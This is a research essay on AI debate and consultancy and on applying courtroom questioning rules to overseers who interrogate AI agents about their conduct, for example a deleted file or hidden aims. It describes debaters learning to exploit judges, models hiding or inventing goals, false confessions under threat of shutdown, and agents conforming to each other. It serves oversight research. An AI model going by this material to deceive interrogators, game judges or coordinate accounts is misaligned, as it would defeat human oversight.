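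Kenton and colleagues didn't test interactive debate, citing Khan and colleagues' result, and the judges in their consultancies always asked questions. Cutting consultancy from three turns to one, which presumably left the consultant no chance to answer a question, made no significant difference. Khan and colleagues, however, found that AI judges became more accurate as consultancies got longer, because dishonest consultants became less persuasive. They suggest that the questions made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant. Longer consultancies also contain more arguments and quotations, so neither experiment isolates the effect of questioning.

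Later human experiments don't settle the matter either. Rahman and colleagues let judges ask questions in both debate and consultancy. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, consultancy judges questioned the consultant, while debate judges only read the debates. The consultancy judges did worse, but this is weak evidence about the effect of questioning because the debate judges also had a second expert.

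No one has therefore measured whether a judge's questions improve verdicts in consultancy. In debate, the best available estimate is that they make no difference for human judges, at least when the debate is about a hidden story. A proper test would keep the consultant, the number of turns and the word limit the same, and replace the judge's questions with a neutral request to continue. It would also need to count separately how often judges accept true and false answers, because questions could make judges more suspicious of both.

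Questions may not help much in consultancy. Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts they examined, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. If the consultant produces nothing damaging, the judge can't tell whether the evidence doesn't exist or the consultant is hiding it. However, the 74% figure would be informative only alongside the same figure for judges who asked no questions.

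Another warning sign comes from Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis of a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others. On factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with a model were significantly less likely to be right, and the same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment. In the original experiment, people who talked to the model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. They said they had cross-examined the model, and Bowman's team thought such strategies had contributed to their success.

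People may ask the model more when a question is hard, so the pattern doesn't prove that the extra questions caused mistakes. But it weakens the claim that cross-examination explained the success. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants could have done well by answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest.

### Is consultancy an unfair comparison?

Consultancy may look bad partly because the experimenters make the consultant argue for a false answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues, who used this design, call it a weak baseline. A model in ordinary use normally argues for its own answer. If its answers are usually correct, a judge who trusts it will do well.

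The New York judges believed about 88% of honest consultants and rejected 60% of dishonest ones, which gives 74% accuracy when half the consultants are honest. If 90% of the consultants were honest and the judges behaved the same way, their accuracy would be 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 85%. That is slightly better than the 84% for debate, but accepting every answer would give 90%. Real judges would probably become more trusting if they knew that most consultants were honest, so this calculation can't replace an experiment.

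Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would choose itself. They used existing sessions in which the assigned answer matched the model's own choice. That choice was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of question. The AI judges were about equally convinced by the consultant whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one.

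In the matching version of debate, where one debater argued for its own choice and the other had to oppose it, judges were much better at spotting a wrong choice and somewhat worse at accepting a right one. When judges relied on debaters to quote a hidden article, open consultancy was more accurate overall, because the consultant was usually right. The better method depends on whether the overseer cares more about average accuracy or about catching the model's mistakes. For training, Kenton and colleagues care more about catching mistakes, because a judge that accepts them will reward the model for repeating them.

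*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a May 2026 experiment designed to meet the objection more fully. One model, the proposer, wrote its own solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. In debate, a critic read the solution and decided whether to agree or disagree. Consultancy was the same but without the critic. No model had to defend an answer it hadn't chosen. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution.

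The scores below use macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge can't score well on this measure by accepting every solution.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from adding the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
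| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The first three gains were statistically significant, although the one for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those three pairings, the critic lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points and left its rejection rate for correct solutions about the same. The advantage of debate therefore doesn't come entirely from forcing a consultant to lie.

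Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings that gained nothing, judges did much less checking of their own once there was a critic. They summarised the critic's disagreement instead of testing it against the problem. This explanation is only a plausible hypothesis, because there were just five pairings and the models that benefited were also the most capable.

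Letting the proposer and critic reply to each other made no measurable difference. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening judgment. Elasky and colleagues also briefly tested letting the judge ask questions, found no significant effect on accuracy, and left judge questions out of the main experiment. For problems that a judge can check, a single independent critique may be a safeguard that takes less computation than a long exchange.

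A stronger version of the objection is that the consultant should first be trained to convince the judge, which might make its mistakes much harder to notice. According to Recchia and colleagues, Roger, who proposed open consultancy in 2024, argued for this training. The consultants in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues were not trained this way, so neither experiment shows how debate compares with that tougher baseline.

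### Training models to win debates

Supporters of debate hope to use it to train models by rewarding them when a judge accepts their arguments. This will produce truthful models only if practice improves true arguments more than false ones. Khan and colleagues tested the idea without training by having the software select the most persuasive of several drafts. The judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the honest side improved more than the dishonest side. With more persuasive consultants, the judge became less accurate.

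Kenton and colleagues found a weaker effect across a wider range of questions. More persuasive debaters made verdicts only slightly more accurate, and choosing the best of four drafts made no clear difference. Choosing among drafts is also a limited substitute for training, which can teach a model arguments it would never otherwise have written.

Results from training are starting to appear. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kenton and others as the first evidence that training through debate reduces reward hacking compared with standard reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the ratings that people supply in RLHF. They also cite 2026 work by Wells and others, who trained debaters with a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy on math problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

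These two findings are compatible. An opponent can expose a shortcut that a single rater would miss, which makes that kind of cheating less rewarding. But a debater's reward still depends on the judge's verdict, so the debater can gain from any mistake the judge makes regularly. The opponent may not be able to prevent this if the judge ignores a good rebuttal, or the opponent may learn the same trick.

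Khan and colleagues' AI judges had weaknesses that a debater could exploit. They favoured longer arguments and answers in a particular position, and they sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified. The researchers limited the length of arguments and had the judges assess each debate twice, with the order reversed. Such fixes work for biases that somebody has noticed, but a debater could learn to exploit others during training.

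Using several judges might make exploitation harder if they don't share weaknesses. Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of human judges in groups of three, giving more weight to more confident verdicts. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further.

For AI judges, the make-up of the panel mattered more than its size. When panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Discussion did not improve accuracy in panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, where a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. The different models also had different personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. None of these panels faced debaters that had trained against them.

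## Legal rules on how questions are put

Courts restrict how lawyers can question witnesses, as well as relying on jurors to discount the answers to badly put questions. In US federal trials, the Federal Rules of Evidence set most of these limits, and the judge enforces them, usually when a lawyer objects. A rule is worth borrowing for AI models if it guards against a distortion that also affects their answers and an overseer can apply it without a judge.

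### Leading questions

Rule 611(c), as published by the U.S. Congress, discourages leading questions on direct examination, when lawyers question witnesses they have called themselves. It ordinarily allows them on cross-examination and with hostile witnesses. The drafting committee wrote, in notes printed in the U.S. Code's *Rule 611* (2010), that the suggestive power of a leading question is generally undesirable. According to *§ 20.03 Leading Questions*, a chapter of a legal treatise, the law makes an exception for cross-examination because it assumes that a witness is then less open to suggestion.

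The word "ordinarily" lets the judge forbid leading questions when the cross-examination is one "in form only", as when one side calls the opposing party as a witness and that party's own lawyer then cross-examines them. The usual assumption that a witness will resist the cross-examiner's suggestions fails here, because the witness wants to help the questioner. It also fails for a model that tends to agree with its user, which responds like a friendly witness even when the overseer is testing its account. The ban on leading questions therefore applies to models even in cross-examination, unless tests show that the model in question resists suggestion.

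An overseer also needs a definition of leading questions that goes beyond grammar. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal choices, such as what to name a cat, and tested both options so that a model's own preference would cancel out. The models said yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time. "Luna is the better choice, right?" is obviously leading, but it lowered agreement to 41%. Ending the sentence with "maybe?" raised it to 68%. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement was 24 points higher than for the plain question, with increases in 105 of the 106 models.

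Older models tended to agree more when a question ended in "right?", and newer ones less. Compared with the plain question, GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often when "right?" was added, but 48 points more often when the user had already settled on the answer. A ban on questions ending in "right?" would prohibit a form that many new models resist and allow the forms that sway them. Both options were defensible in every case, so the experiment measured agreement, not accuracy.

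Other experiments suggest that statements sway models more than questions do. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found that suggestions worded as commands had the strongest and most consistent effect on six models. In *Ask don't tell*, Parikh, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found that sycophancy rose as users went from asking a question to making a statement to expressing a conviction. For models, the rule against leading questions should cover the whole message, because an overseer who writes three sentences of suspicion before a neutral question is still leading the model.

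### Harassing and repeated questions

Rule 611(a) requires the judge to control questioning so that it helps find the truth, doesn't waste time, and protects witnesses from harassment or undue embarrassment. The drafting committee cites a 1931 Supreme Court decision that judges should stop questions meant "merely to harass, annoy or humiliate", but adds that lawyers may still try to discredit the witness. Lawyers can also object that a question has been "asked and answered". Cross-examiners may repeat themselves more than lawyers on direct examination, according to a guide to objections in California from PLI, a legal training organisation, but the judge can stop a cross-examiner who isn't making progress.

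Repeating a question can make a model's answers less accurate, whether or not the model has any interest in avoiding embarrassment. This happens mainly when the repetition implies doubt. In Tran's experiment, objecting to an answer reduced accuracy far more than neutrally asking again. Yao and colleagues used "What is your final answer?" as a neutral comparison for "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", and an overseer who needs a follow-up could use the neutral wording.

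The limit on repetition should also apply to questions put to a model within one conversation. An overseer might allow one neutral follow-up and then require any further challenge to contain new evidence. The limit shouldn't apply across separate copies of the model, because asking twenty copies the same question measures how much the answer varies without signalling to any of them that the questioner is dissatisfied. The overseer should set the number of copies beforehand and report every reply, just as a judge in a debate needs to see more than the one contradiction a debater picked out.

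### Two questions in one, and questions that assume a fact

A compound question contains two or more questions. If the witness answers yes, nobody can be sure what the yes applies to. In *Glass v. State*, an Alabama case about a quarrel, the lawyer asked a witness in a single question whether the trouble came from issues with his wife and whether it had started over the Glass family. The trial judge upheld an objection, and the appeals court agreed that the question was double, vague and based on facts not in evidence.

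Models can also become less accurate when asked several questions at once. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) took tasks that each model had solved alone in all three attempts and put several into one prompt. Claude Opus 5 was about 7 percentage points less accurate with ten difficult science questions in one prompt than when it answered them singly, and some small models lost much more. The models had plenty of room to reply but spent less reasoning on each task. In a typical case, the reasoning per task shrank in proportion to *k*<sup>−0.54</sup>, where *k* is the number of tasks, so each of ten tasks would get about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. The tasks that needed the most reasoning were affected most.

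Short factual questions showed no such loss. An overseer can therefore ask for five file names in one message, but should ask separately whether a plan is consistent with its stated purpose. The experiment combined unrelated tasks, each with its own answer, so it doesn't measure the ambiguity that worries courts. But that ambiguity follows from logic and doesn't need experimental proof. The rule against compound questions also applies to AI models, except for lists of simple facts that the model can answer one by one.

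A question can also ask one clear thing but assume a fact nobody has established, as in "Why did you fabricate the citation?" Better Chancery's *An Objectionable Objection* (2011) explains that lawyers have broad scope to develop new facts, but not by asking questions that treat unproved facts as true. A witness who answers without challenging the assumption seems to concede it.

Reasoning models often fail to challenge such assumptions. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested several widely used models on questions about health, science and general knowledge. Reasoning models were 2% to 11% more accurate than other models, but still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false assumptions. Their answers also varied with how strongly the question expressed the assumption. Models may do worse when an overseer asks about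 their own conduct, because they may have no independent source to check. In the distillation experiment, the student model invented a goal after being told that it had one and must not deny it.

An overseer could instead tell the model to look for false assumptions, but that can harm its answers to ordinary questions. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) finds that models that check assumptions poorly become worse at question answering in general, and that this harm is easy to miss because many benchmarks contain far more false assumptions than real questions do. Removing the assumption from the question is safer. The overseer can apply the legal rule unchanged, first asking whether the act took place and asking why only after establishing that it did.

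### Keeping witnesses apart

Rule 615 requires the judge, if either side asks, to send witnesses out of the courtroom so that they can't hear each other testify. The judge can also forbid anyone to tell them what was said. The drafting committee's note in the U.S. Code (2012) gives the purpose as "discouraging and exposing fabrication, inaccuracy, and collusion". Honest witnesses need the rule too, because people who hear others testify may change their own testimony without realising it, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *Evidence and Trial Advocacy Workshop*.

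Models also shift towards what others have said, although estimates vary widely with the set-up. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group unanimously give a wrong answer, and they went along with the group 32% of the time. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models that could solve at least 70% of the tasks conformed 10.4% of the time. Each model conformed most on the tasks that models found hardest. Overseers are likely to ask about hard cases, so the low average may understate how often models would conform to what they are told.

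In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), every model tested conformed, mainly when the group's answer was close to its own. Answers far from the model's own had almost no effect, and ten other participants were often no more persuasive than five. An agent that has read another agent's statement might therefore adopt a slightly different time or file name but resist an outright invention. Such small changes are hard to spot, and they make the two accounts seem to corroborate each other.

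Agents can also conform without being told to fit in. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave agents a private belief and let them watch a group conversation. Three of the eight models conformed more than 83% of the time, even after the researchers removed the instruction to fit in and the statement that others were supportive. When agents act in sequence, one agent's deference can lead the next to defer too. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studies how one agent's recommendation becomes evidence for later agents.

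Witness exclusion can also be applied to AI agents, and an overseer can apply it more strictly than a court can. The overseer questions each agent before that agent sees any other agent's account, and removes shared notes, messages and summaries of earlier interviews from what the agent can read. This can't undo what the agents told each other while they were working. Copies of one model also aren't independent witnesses, even when questioned separately, because their shared training can lead them all to make the same error, as the research on self-consistent errors found.

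### Vulnerable witnesses

England and Wales have special procedures for witnesses who are especially suggestible or easily confused, such as young children. The official interviewing guidance, *Achieving Best Evidence*, recommends building rapport, asking open questions and avoiding leading prompts (Morlat and Alison, 2026, *Improving Interviews with Children in Abuse Cases*). One American interviewer told Morlat and Alison that with open questions, "I'm not putting words in their mouth". In court, the Criminal Procedure Rules let judges decide in advance how lawyers may question a vulnerable witness, for how long, and which questions they may not ask. A judge can also excuse a lawyer from having to put every part of the case to the witness.

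These English limits apply during cross-examination, where the American rule ordinarily allows leading questions. The American drafting committee also lists children among the witnesses whom lawyers may lead on direct examination, presumably because some would otherwise say very little. Models rarely fail to answer, so that reason seldom applies to them, and the English approach suits them better.

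Deciding which models need protection is harder. The guidance quotes *R v B*, a 2010 judgment in which the Court of Appeal said of a child's competence to testify that "the decision is a decision about the individual child", not one settled by age. Model size and release date are similarly poor guides. In Parikh's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 42 points less often when the question ended in "right?", while DeepSeek-v3.2 agreed 21 points more often. The models ranked in a similar order across different wordings, so a short test can help predict how a particular model will respond later.

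The English limits apply to models with some changes. Before the real questions, the overseer asks the model about things with known answers, suggesting the right answer and a wrong one equally often. If the model goes along with both kinds of suggestion, the overseer uses only open, neutral questions and gives less weight to its admissions. A good score on these questions shouldn't lift the restrictions on questions about the model's own aims, for which the overseer has no comparable test. It is also unclear what building rapport with a model would mean, though Casademunt and colleagues found that ordinary chat before a sensitive question made two censored models somewhat more honest.

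### Permission to say "I don't know"

Interviewers often begin by telling a child that it is fine to say "I don't know" and that the child should correct any mistakes the interviewer makes. Brown, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules*, tested how well 99 children used such rules. The children, 44 of whom had intellectual disabilities, took part in a first-aid and safety event at school. A week later, interviewers explained the rules and had the children practise them. To practise saying "I don't know", for example, a child was asked what was in the interviewer's pocket.

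The interviewers then asked mainly open questions about the event, and 85% of what the children reported was correct. When the children could remember nothing more, the interviewers asked 16 suggestive questions, some of which suggested something false. Accuracy on these was 59%. On the suggestive questions, children who corrected the interviewer more often were more accurate, while those who more often said they didn't know or couldn't remember were less accurate.

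Scoring explains part of this pattern. In the open interview, Brown and colleagues divided the correct details by all the details a child gave, so a child lost nothing by saying "I don't know". For the suggestive questions, they divided the correct answers by the number of questions, so the same reply lowered the child's score. The children gave about three such replies each. If none of those counted as correct, accuracy on the questions they did answer was about 73%. Correcting a false suggestion is also often the same as giving the right answer, which helps explain why the two went together.

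The 59% figure shows that instruction and practice were not enough to make suggestive questions safe. Every child received the rules, so the experiment can't show whether the rules helped. Brown and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which practice made children say "I don't know" more often but didn't make them more accurate.

The same seems to be true of models. Bhalla and Gligorić told models not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence the answer. This instruction reduced the effect of suggestions on some models, left it largely unchanged on others and increased it on at least one. It helped least when the user sounded most certain. They then gave the models ten worked examples of how to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. For most models, this reduced the effect almost to zero.

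The examples also let the models write out five steps of reasoning, while the plain instruction allowed only a one-word answer, so some of the improvement may come from the added reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already leaned slightly against the user's suggestions, leaned further against them after seeing the examples. The questions were matters of debate with no agreed answer, so a model that was swayed less by the user's suggestions was not necessarily more accurate.

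It is still worth telling a model that it may say "I don't know", because this takes one sentence and removes a reason to guess. Tran found that a model offered this choice abstained on nearly all its persistent errors, but also on most of its right answers. The ground rules can be used with models if they are adapted. The overseer should test whether they alter the replies, score "I don't know" separately from a wrong answer, and not use the instruction to justify leading questions.

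### Questioners who don't know the expected answer

Some police forces use blind lineups, run by an officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect. The officer then can't hint at the "right" choice, even unintentionally, or congratulate the witness for making it, as happened in Wells and Bradfield's experiment. Child interviewers take a milder precaution when they tell the child "I don't know what happened", one of the ground rules Brown and colleagues describe.

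In a typed conversation, an overseer reveals little through tone or gesture, so any hints have to come from the words. This makes blinding easy. One person or model can list the events to ask about, including some that nobody suspects, and another can write the questions without knowing which event matters. A third can classify the replies without knowing which model gave them. Similarly, in the study by Brown and colleagues, an assistant recorded the children's use of the rules without knowing how accurate the children had been.

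The case for blind questioning of models rests on evidence about hints, such as Yao and colleagues' finding that merely mentioning an option sways a model, rather than on a comparison of blind and informed questioners. The drawbacks are clearer, since a blind questioner can't recognise an evasive answer to the question that matters or confront the model with a record that contradicts it. Blind questioning suits a first interview with a model, before an informed overseer takes over. The informed overseer can't go first in the same conversation, because the model would then have read their questions before the blind interview began.

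### What only a copyable witness allows

A human witness can't unhear a leading question, and a judge who has allowed one by mistake can do little more than tell the jury to ignore the answer. An overseer can return a model to the point before the question and try another wording, or put each question to a separate copy so that no answer affects the next. The copy's starting point matters, as it does for the frozen copies in debate theory, because a new conversation contains no record of what an agent did earlier. The overseer has to start each copy from a saved state that includes the agent's work, or the copy can only guess.

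Copies also make it possible to measure the pull of a question directly. The overseer suggests yes to some copies and no to others, and keeps everything else the same. Bhalla and Gligorić turn the result into a score:

*S* = log₁₀ [ P(yes | user suggests yes) / P(yes | user suggests no) ].

The formula for *S* adds a tiny constant to both probabilities to avoid dividing by zero. If a model says yes 80% of the time when the user suggests yes and 40% when the user suggests no, the ratio is 2 and *S* is 0.30. A score of zero means the suggestion made no difference, and a negative score means the model tended to answer against it. On moral disputes from Reddit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13 and Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, or ratios of about 1.3 and 3.3.

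The ratio doesn't show how common each answer is. A change from 1% to 2% gives the same score as one from 40% to 80%, so an overseer should keep both percentages. The method avoids a problem that Parikh found with using a neutral question as the baseline. Three apparently neutral wordings drew agreement 31%, 48% and 71% of the time. Compared with these baselines, adding "right?" lowered agreement by 1.4, 7.1 and 17.0 points respectively, so the same models could look almost unaffected or strongly resistant depending on which question the researcher treated as neutral.

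A score near zero doesn't show that the answers are true, because a model that denies everything, however the questions are worded, scores zero whether it is honest or lying.

### Asking an agent about a deleted file

Suppose a file called results.csv disappeared from a project folder between two and three o'clock. An AI agent was tidying the folder at the time, and another agent and an automatic clean-up program also had access. The system log shows that the first agent ran a deletion command, but not which files it removed. The overseer might be tempted to ask the following questions, all in one conversation:

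| Poor question | What is wrong with it | What an answer would show |
|---|---|---|
| You deleted results.csv, didn't you? | It suggests the answer | A yes could be simple agreement. A no is what both an innocent agent and a lying one would say. |
| Why did you delete it, and why didn't you tell anyone? | It asks two things and assumes both the deletion and the silence | An explanation may be an invention to fit the question, so it doesn't confirm the deletion. |
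| Are you sure? The other agent says it saw you do it. | It adds pressure and passes on another witness's account | A switch from no to yes could be a true confession or deference. The agent can no longer give an uncontaminated account. |

If the other agent never said that, the last question also uses a false witness, the tactic that led innocent typists to confess to pressing a forbidden key.

It would be better for the overseer to preserve the log, save the agent's state from two o'clock and from three o'clock, and write down the questions and how to count the replies before asking anything. The overseer then puts each question to, say, twenty fresh copies of the agent, made from the three o'clock state unless the table gives another source.

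| Better question | What the answers would show |
|---|---|
| What did you do in the project folder, in order? It's fine to say you don't know. | If the copies mention deleting results.csv, the question didn't put the idea there. If they don't, they may have left out a detail, not know, or be hiding it. |
| What, if anything, did you do to results.csv? (Other copies get the same question about files that are still there.) | If copies also claim to have deleted files that still exist, their admissions about results.csv deserve little weight. |
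| The same question about results.csv, put to copies from two o'clock | These copies come from before the file disappeared. If they admit deleting it as often as the later copies do, the admission is not evidence. |
| I think you deleted results.csv. Did you? (Other copies read "I don't think you deleted results.csv. Did you?") | If the answers follow the suggestion, the wording is producing them. If they stay the same, it isn't, but they could still be false. |
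| What led to the deletion? (Only if the records or earlier answers have established that the agent did it. A different model also gets the log and the question.) | If both give the same reason, the agent may be inferring it from the log, as an outsider would. |

Suppose 18 of the 20 later copies say that they deleted results.csv, compared with one of the 20 earlier copies, and none claims to have deleted a file that still exists. Something during the hour must have changed the replies. The deletion is the most likely cause, but the agent might instead have looked for the file, received an error message and concluded that it had deleted the file. The overseer can check this by asking which command deleted the file and comparing the answer with the log.

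If all the copies deny it under every wording, suggestive wording isn't causing the denials. The agent may be innocent, may not know which files its command removed, or may be hiding what it did. More questions of the same kind won't show which is true, so the overseer should next check backups, file permissions and the clean-up program's own records.

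## Legal rules on what answers prove, and on evidence from machines

An overseer often has to judge answers that a model has already given, sometimes to badly put questions. Courts also have rules for judging such answers. Some rules exist because certain answers are likely to be false, and those rules apply to any model whose answers go wrong in the same way. Other rules protect the rights or dignity of the person answering. Evidence about a model's accuracy can't show whether the model deserves that protection, so extending these rules to models needs a separate argument.

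### When a witness has told two stories

Suppose a witness told the police that a car was green and tells the court that it was blue. Until recently, jurors in US federal courts could treat the contradiction as a reason to doubt the witness, but they couldn't treat the earlier statement as evidence that the car was green unless the witness had made it under oath at a formal proceeding. The Supreme Court (2026) amended Rule 801, effective 1 December 2026, to let jurors use any testifying witness's earlier inconsistent statements as proof. Minutes of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), which drafted the amendment, record that supporters welcomed an end to confusing jury instructions.

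The reason, according to a draft note published by the American Association for Justice (2024), is that the witness is in court, so lawyers can cross-examine them about the earlier statement. Under Rule 613, the witness must also normally get a chance to explain or deny that statement before the other side introduces outside evidence of it (American Association for Justice, *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024*).

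That reason is weak for a suggestible model, which may apologise or invent an explanation when asked why it changed its answer. What happened between the two answers is a better guide to which one is right. Tran's trivia experiment compared Qwen2.5-7B's answers before and after a user objected. In cases where exactly one answer was right, it was the first about 86% of the time after a bare objection. When the user also supplied the right answer, it was the second about 81% of the time. An overseer should therefore keep both answers and trust the earlier one more if the model was only pressured in between. If the model saw a relevant record in between, the later answer may be better.

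A strategic model may also tell the truth only after someone confronts it, as many of the coached children did. And some contradictions arise from chance or wording, so an explanation is still worth asking for if the overseer can check it. If the model says it used a word in an unusual sense, the overseer can ask a copy of the model saved before the challenge what the word meant.

The legal rule concerns one person who has changed their account. When two copies of a model give different answers in separate conversations, neither copy has changed its account. The different answers show how much the model's answers vary, which is useful to know but is weak evidence of whether the model is honest.

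### Confessions made under pressure

Under section 76 of England's Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, the defence can challenge a confession on two grounds. The first is that the police obtained it by oppression, which includes torture, inhuman or degrading treatment, and the use or threat of violence. The second is that it resulted from something said or done that was likely, in the circumstances, to make any resulting confession unreliable. If the defence raises either ground, the court must exclude the confession, even if it may be true, unless the prosecution proves beyond reasonable doubt that the police didn't obtain it that way. On the second ground, the judge considers how such questioning would affect the reliability of confessions in general.

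A judge can only estimate that effect, but an overseer can measure it with control models, which are known not to have done the thing in question. The overseer gives them the same instructions and the same questions in the same order. Prasanna and colleagues' student without a quirk was such a control. It invented a goal, which showed that their strictest instructions could produce a false confession.

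A few runs without a confession are weak evidence that a control model rarely confesses falsely. If the model is questioned 40 times and never confesses, its true rate of false confession could still be as high as about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the suspect model confesses 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is then at least about 8. Showing that the false-confession rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a confession, which would raise the ratio to at least 60.

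These figures apply only to the control that the overseer tested, and false-confession rates differ widely between models. The best control is closely related to the suspect, such as the same model before the suspicious training or an agent's saved state from before the incident. But such a control may share the suspect's flaw. If both confess, the overseer can't tell whether the questions caused false confessions or both models are guilty, so a second control with a different origin helps. The overseer also needs a model organism with the same flaw to measure how often a guilty model confesses, which these controls don't measure.

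Courts exclude a doubtful confession, whereas an overseer who has measured the likelihood ratio can keep it and weigh it accordingly. Without a measurement, the confession is still useful as a lead. Section 76 similarly lets the prosecution use facts that the police discovered through an excluded confession. If an agent under heavy pressure names a hidden file and the file exists, the file is evidence however the overseer learned of it. But the overseer should check when the file was created, in case the agent made it after being questioned.

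Reliability alone is a good reason not to threaten models, since the threat of shutdown led two of the three models tested by Marioriyad and colleagues to contradict themselves. But reliability doesn't explain why English law excludes a confession obtained by police violence even when it is probably true. The usual reasons are that nobody should be treated that way, that the state shouldn't benefit from it, and that exclusion discourages the police from trying. The first reason applies to a model only if the model can be wronged, and no test of its answers settles that. The last reason could apply to an AI company whether or not models can be wronged, since staff have less reason to use threats if the resulting admissions don't count.

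The right to silence is also mainly a protection for the accused. Unless someone shows that models have such a right, an overseer may insist on an answer and treat a refusal as a reason to look further. That reason is stronger when innocent models rarely refuse the same question.

### Confirming a confession from another source

In 1660 William Harrison disappeared from the English town of Chipping Campden. His servant John Perry said that he, his mother and his brother were involved in killing Harrison, and all three were hanged. Harrison came home in 1662. Many American states guard against such cases by requiring evidence, apart from the confession, that a crime took place. US federal courts require independent evidence that the confession is trustworthy, a rule the Supreme Court set out in *Opper v. United States* (1954). Scots law also requires corroboration, but accepts a confession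 containing details that only the culprit would know, if those details prove true. England has no general requirement of this kind.

In the deleted-file example, a backup could prove that results.csv existed and then vanished. That rules out a confession to something that never happened, but it doesn't connect the agent to the deletion. A log entry might make that connection, and the questioner can also use a detail from the log to test the confession.

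In the earlier invented case, a confession raised the probability of cheating from 10% to 53%. Suppose the overseer has also kept one logged detail secret, such as the exact time of the act, and that among models that confess, guilty ones get this detail right 20 times as often as innocent ones. A correct answer then raises the probability to about 96%. If the models could read the log, guilty and innocent ones would get the detail right equally often, and the probability would stay at 53%. An overseer should therefore restrict access to the logs before the interview and keep their contents out of the questions.

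A model's hidden aims don't appear in logs, but its behaviour can sometimes corroborate a later admission. The corroboration is good if the model acts on its secret in a task where nobody has mentioned it, as in Cooney and colleagues' French translation test.

How much corroboration to require depends partly on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free because they consider it worse to convict an innocent one. An overseer deciding whether to investigate has different priorities. If an investigation takes one day's work and missing a real flaw would waste twenty, it is worth investigating whenever the chance of a flaw is above 5%. Many uncorroborated admissions would pass that test. Scrapping or retraining an expensive model would need stronger evidence.

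An AI model's denials need corroboration too, and the comparison with criminal law is misleading here. A defendant who denies a crime doesn't have to prove innocence, because the prosecution has the burden of proof. But a developer who wants to release a model is usually the one claiming that it's safe. If the developer offers the model's denial of a hidden aim as support for that claim, it makes sense to ask for independent evidence that the denial is true.

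### Keeping the whole record

Codes of practice under the 1984 Act generally require English police to record their interviews with suspects. A recording settles arguments about what was said, and it shows whether the suspect or the officer first mentioned an incriminating detail. It also protects suspects from invented confessions and officers from false complaints.

Under the Pennsylvania rule reproduced in *Part 8 · Hearsay*, a witness's earlier oral statement can serve as proof if a verbatim electronic recording was made at the time. The federal drafters were less strict, reasoning in an explanation published by U.S. Courts that an unrecorded statement is no harder to prove than any other unrecorded fact.

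That may be reasonable for conversations between people. With a model, recording takes very little effort, and leaving out attempts can badly distort the evidence. A model that falsely confesses once in a hundred attempts will more likely than not have confessed by the 69th. Someone who sees only the transcript of the confession may think the model confessed the first time it was asked.

The record should therefore include the failed attempts and those made while the overseer was still trying out questions. It should also include the instructions given to the model, any written reasoning, the exact model version and the randomness setting, because without these nobody can put the same questions to a control.

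### Machines that nobody can question

Courts already hear much evidence from machines that can't answer questions. Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, charged with illegally re-entering the United States, said that officers had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. An officer had entered coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a labelled marker north of the border. The appeals court accepted that if a person had placed the marker, it would have been "classic hearsay", an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. The court held that the hearsay rule didn't apply, because a program had placed the marker.

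Roth's *Machine Testimony* (2017) uses this case to argue that evidence law has no coherent way of testing machines. Lawyers cross-examine people to find out whether they are lying, speaking ambiguously, misremembering or mistaken about what they saw. A machine's programming, or what it has learned, can make it produce a falsehood by design, even though it has no dishonest character or fading memory. Its output can also be ambiguous, and it can analyse an event wrongly.

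Questioning a person about the machine often doesn't expose these errors. An expert witness may just repeat the machine's output, and Roth warns that this can create a "veneer of scrutiny" while the machine goes largely unexamined. Questioning the programmer may also miss errors, because the programmer isn't the only source of the output, especially if the machine learned its behaviour from data.

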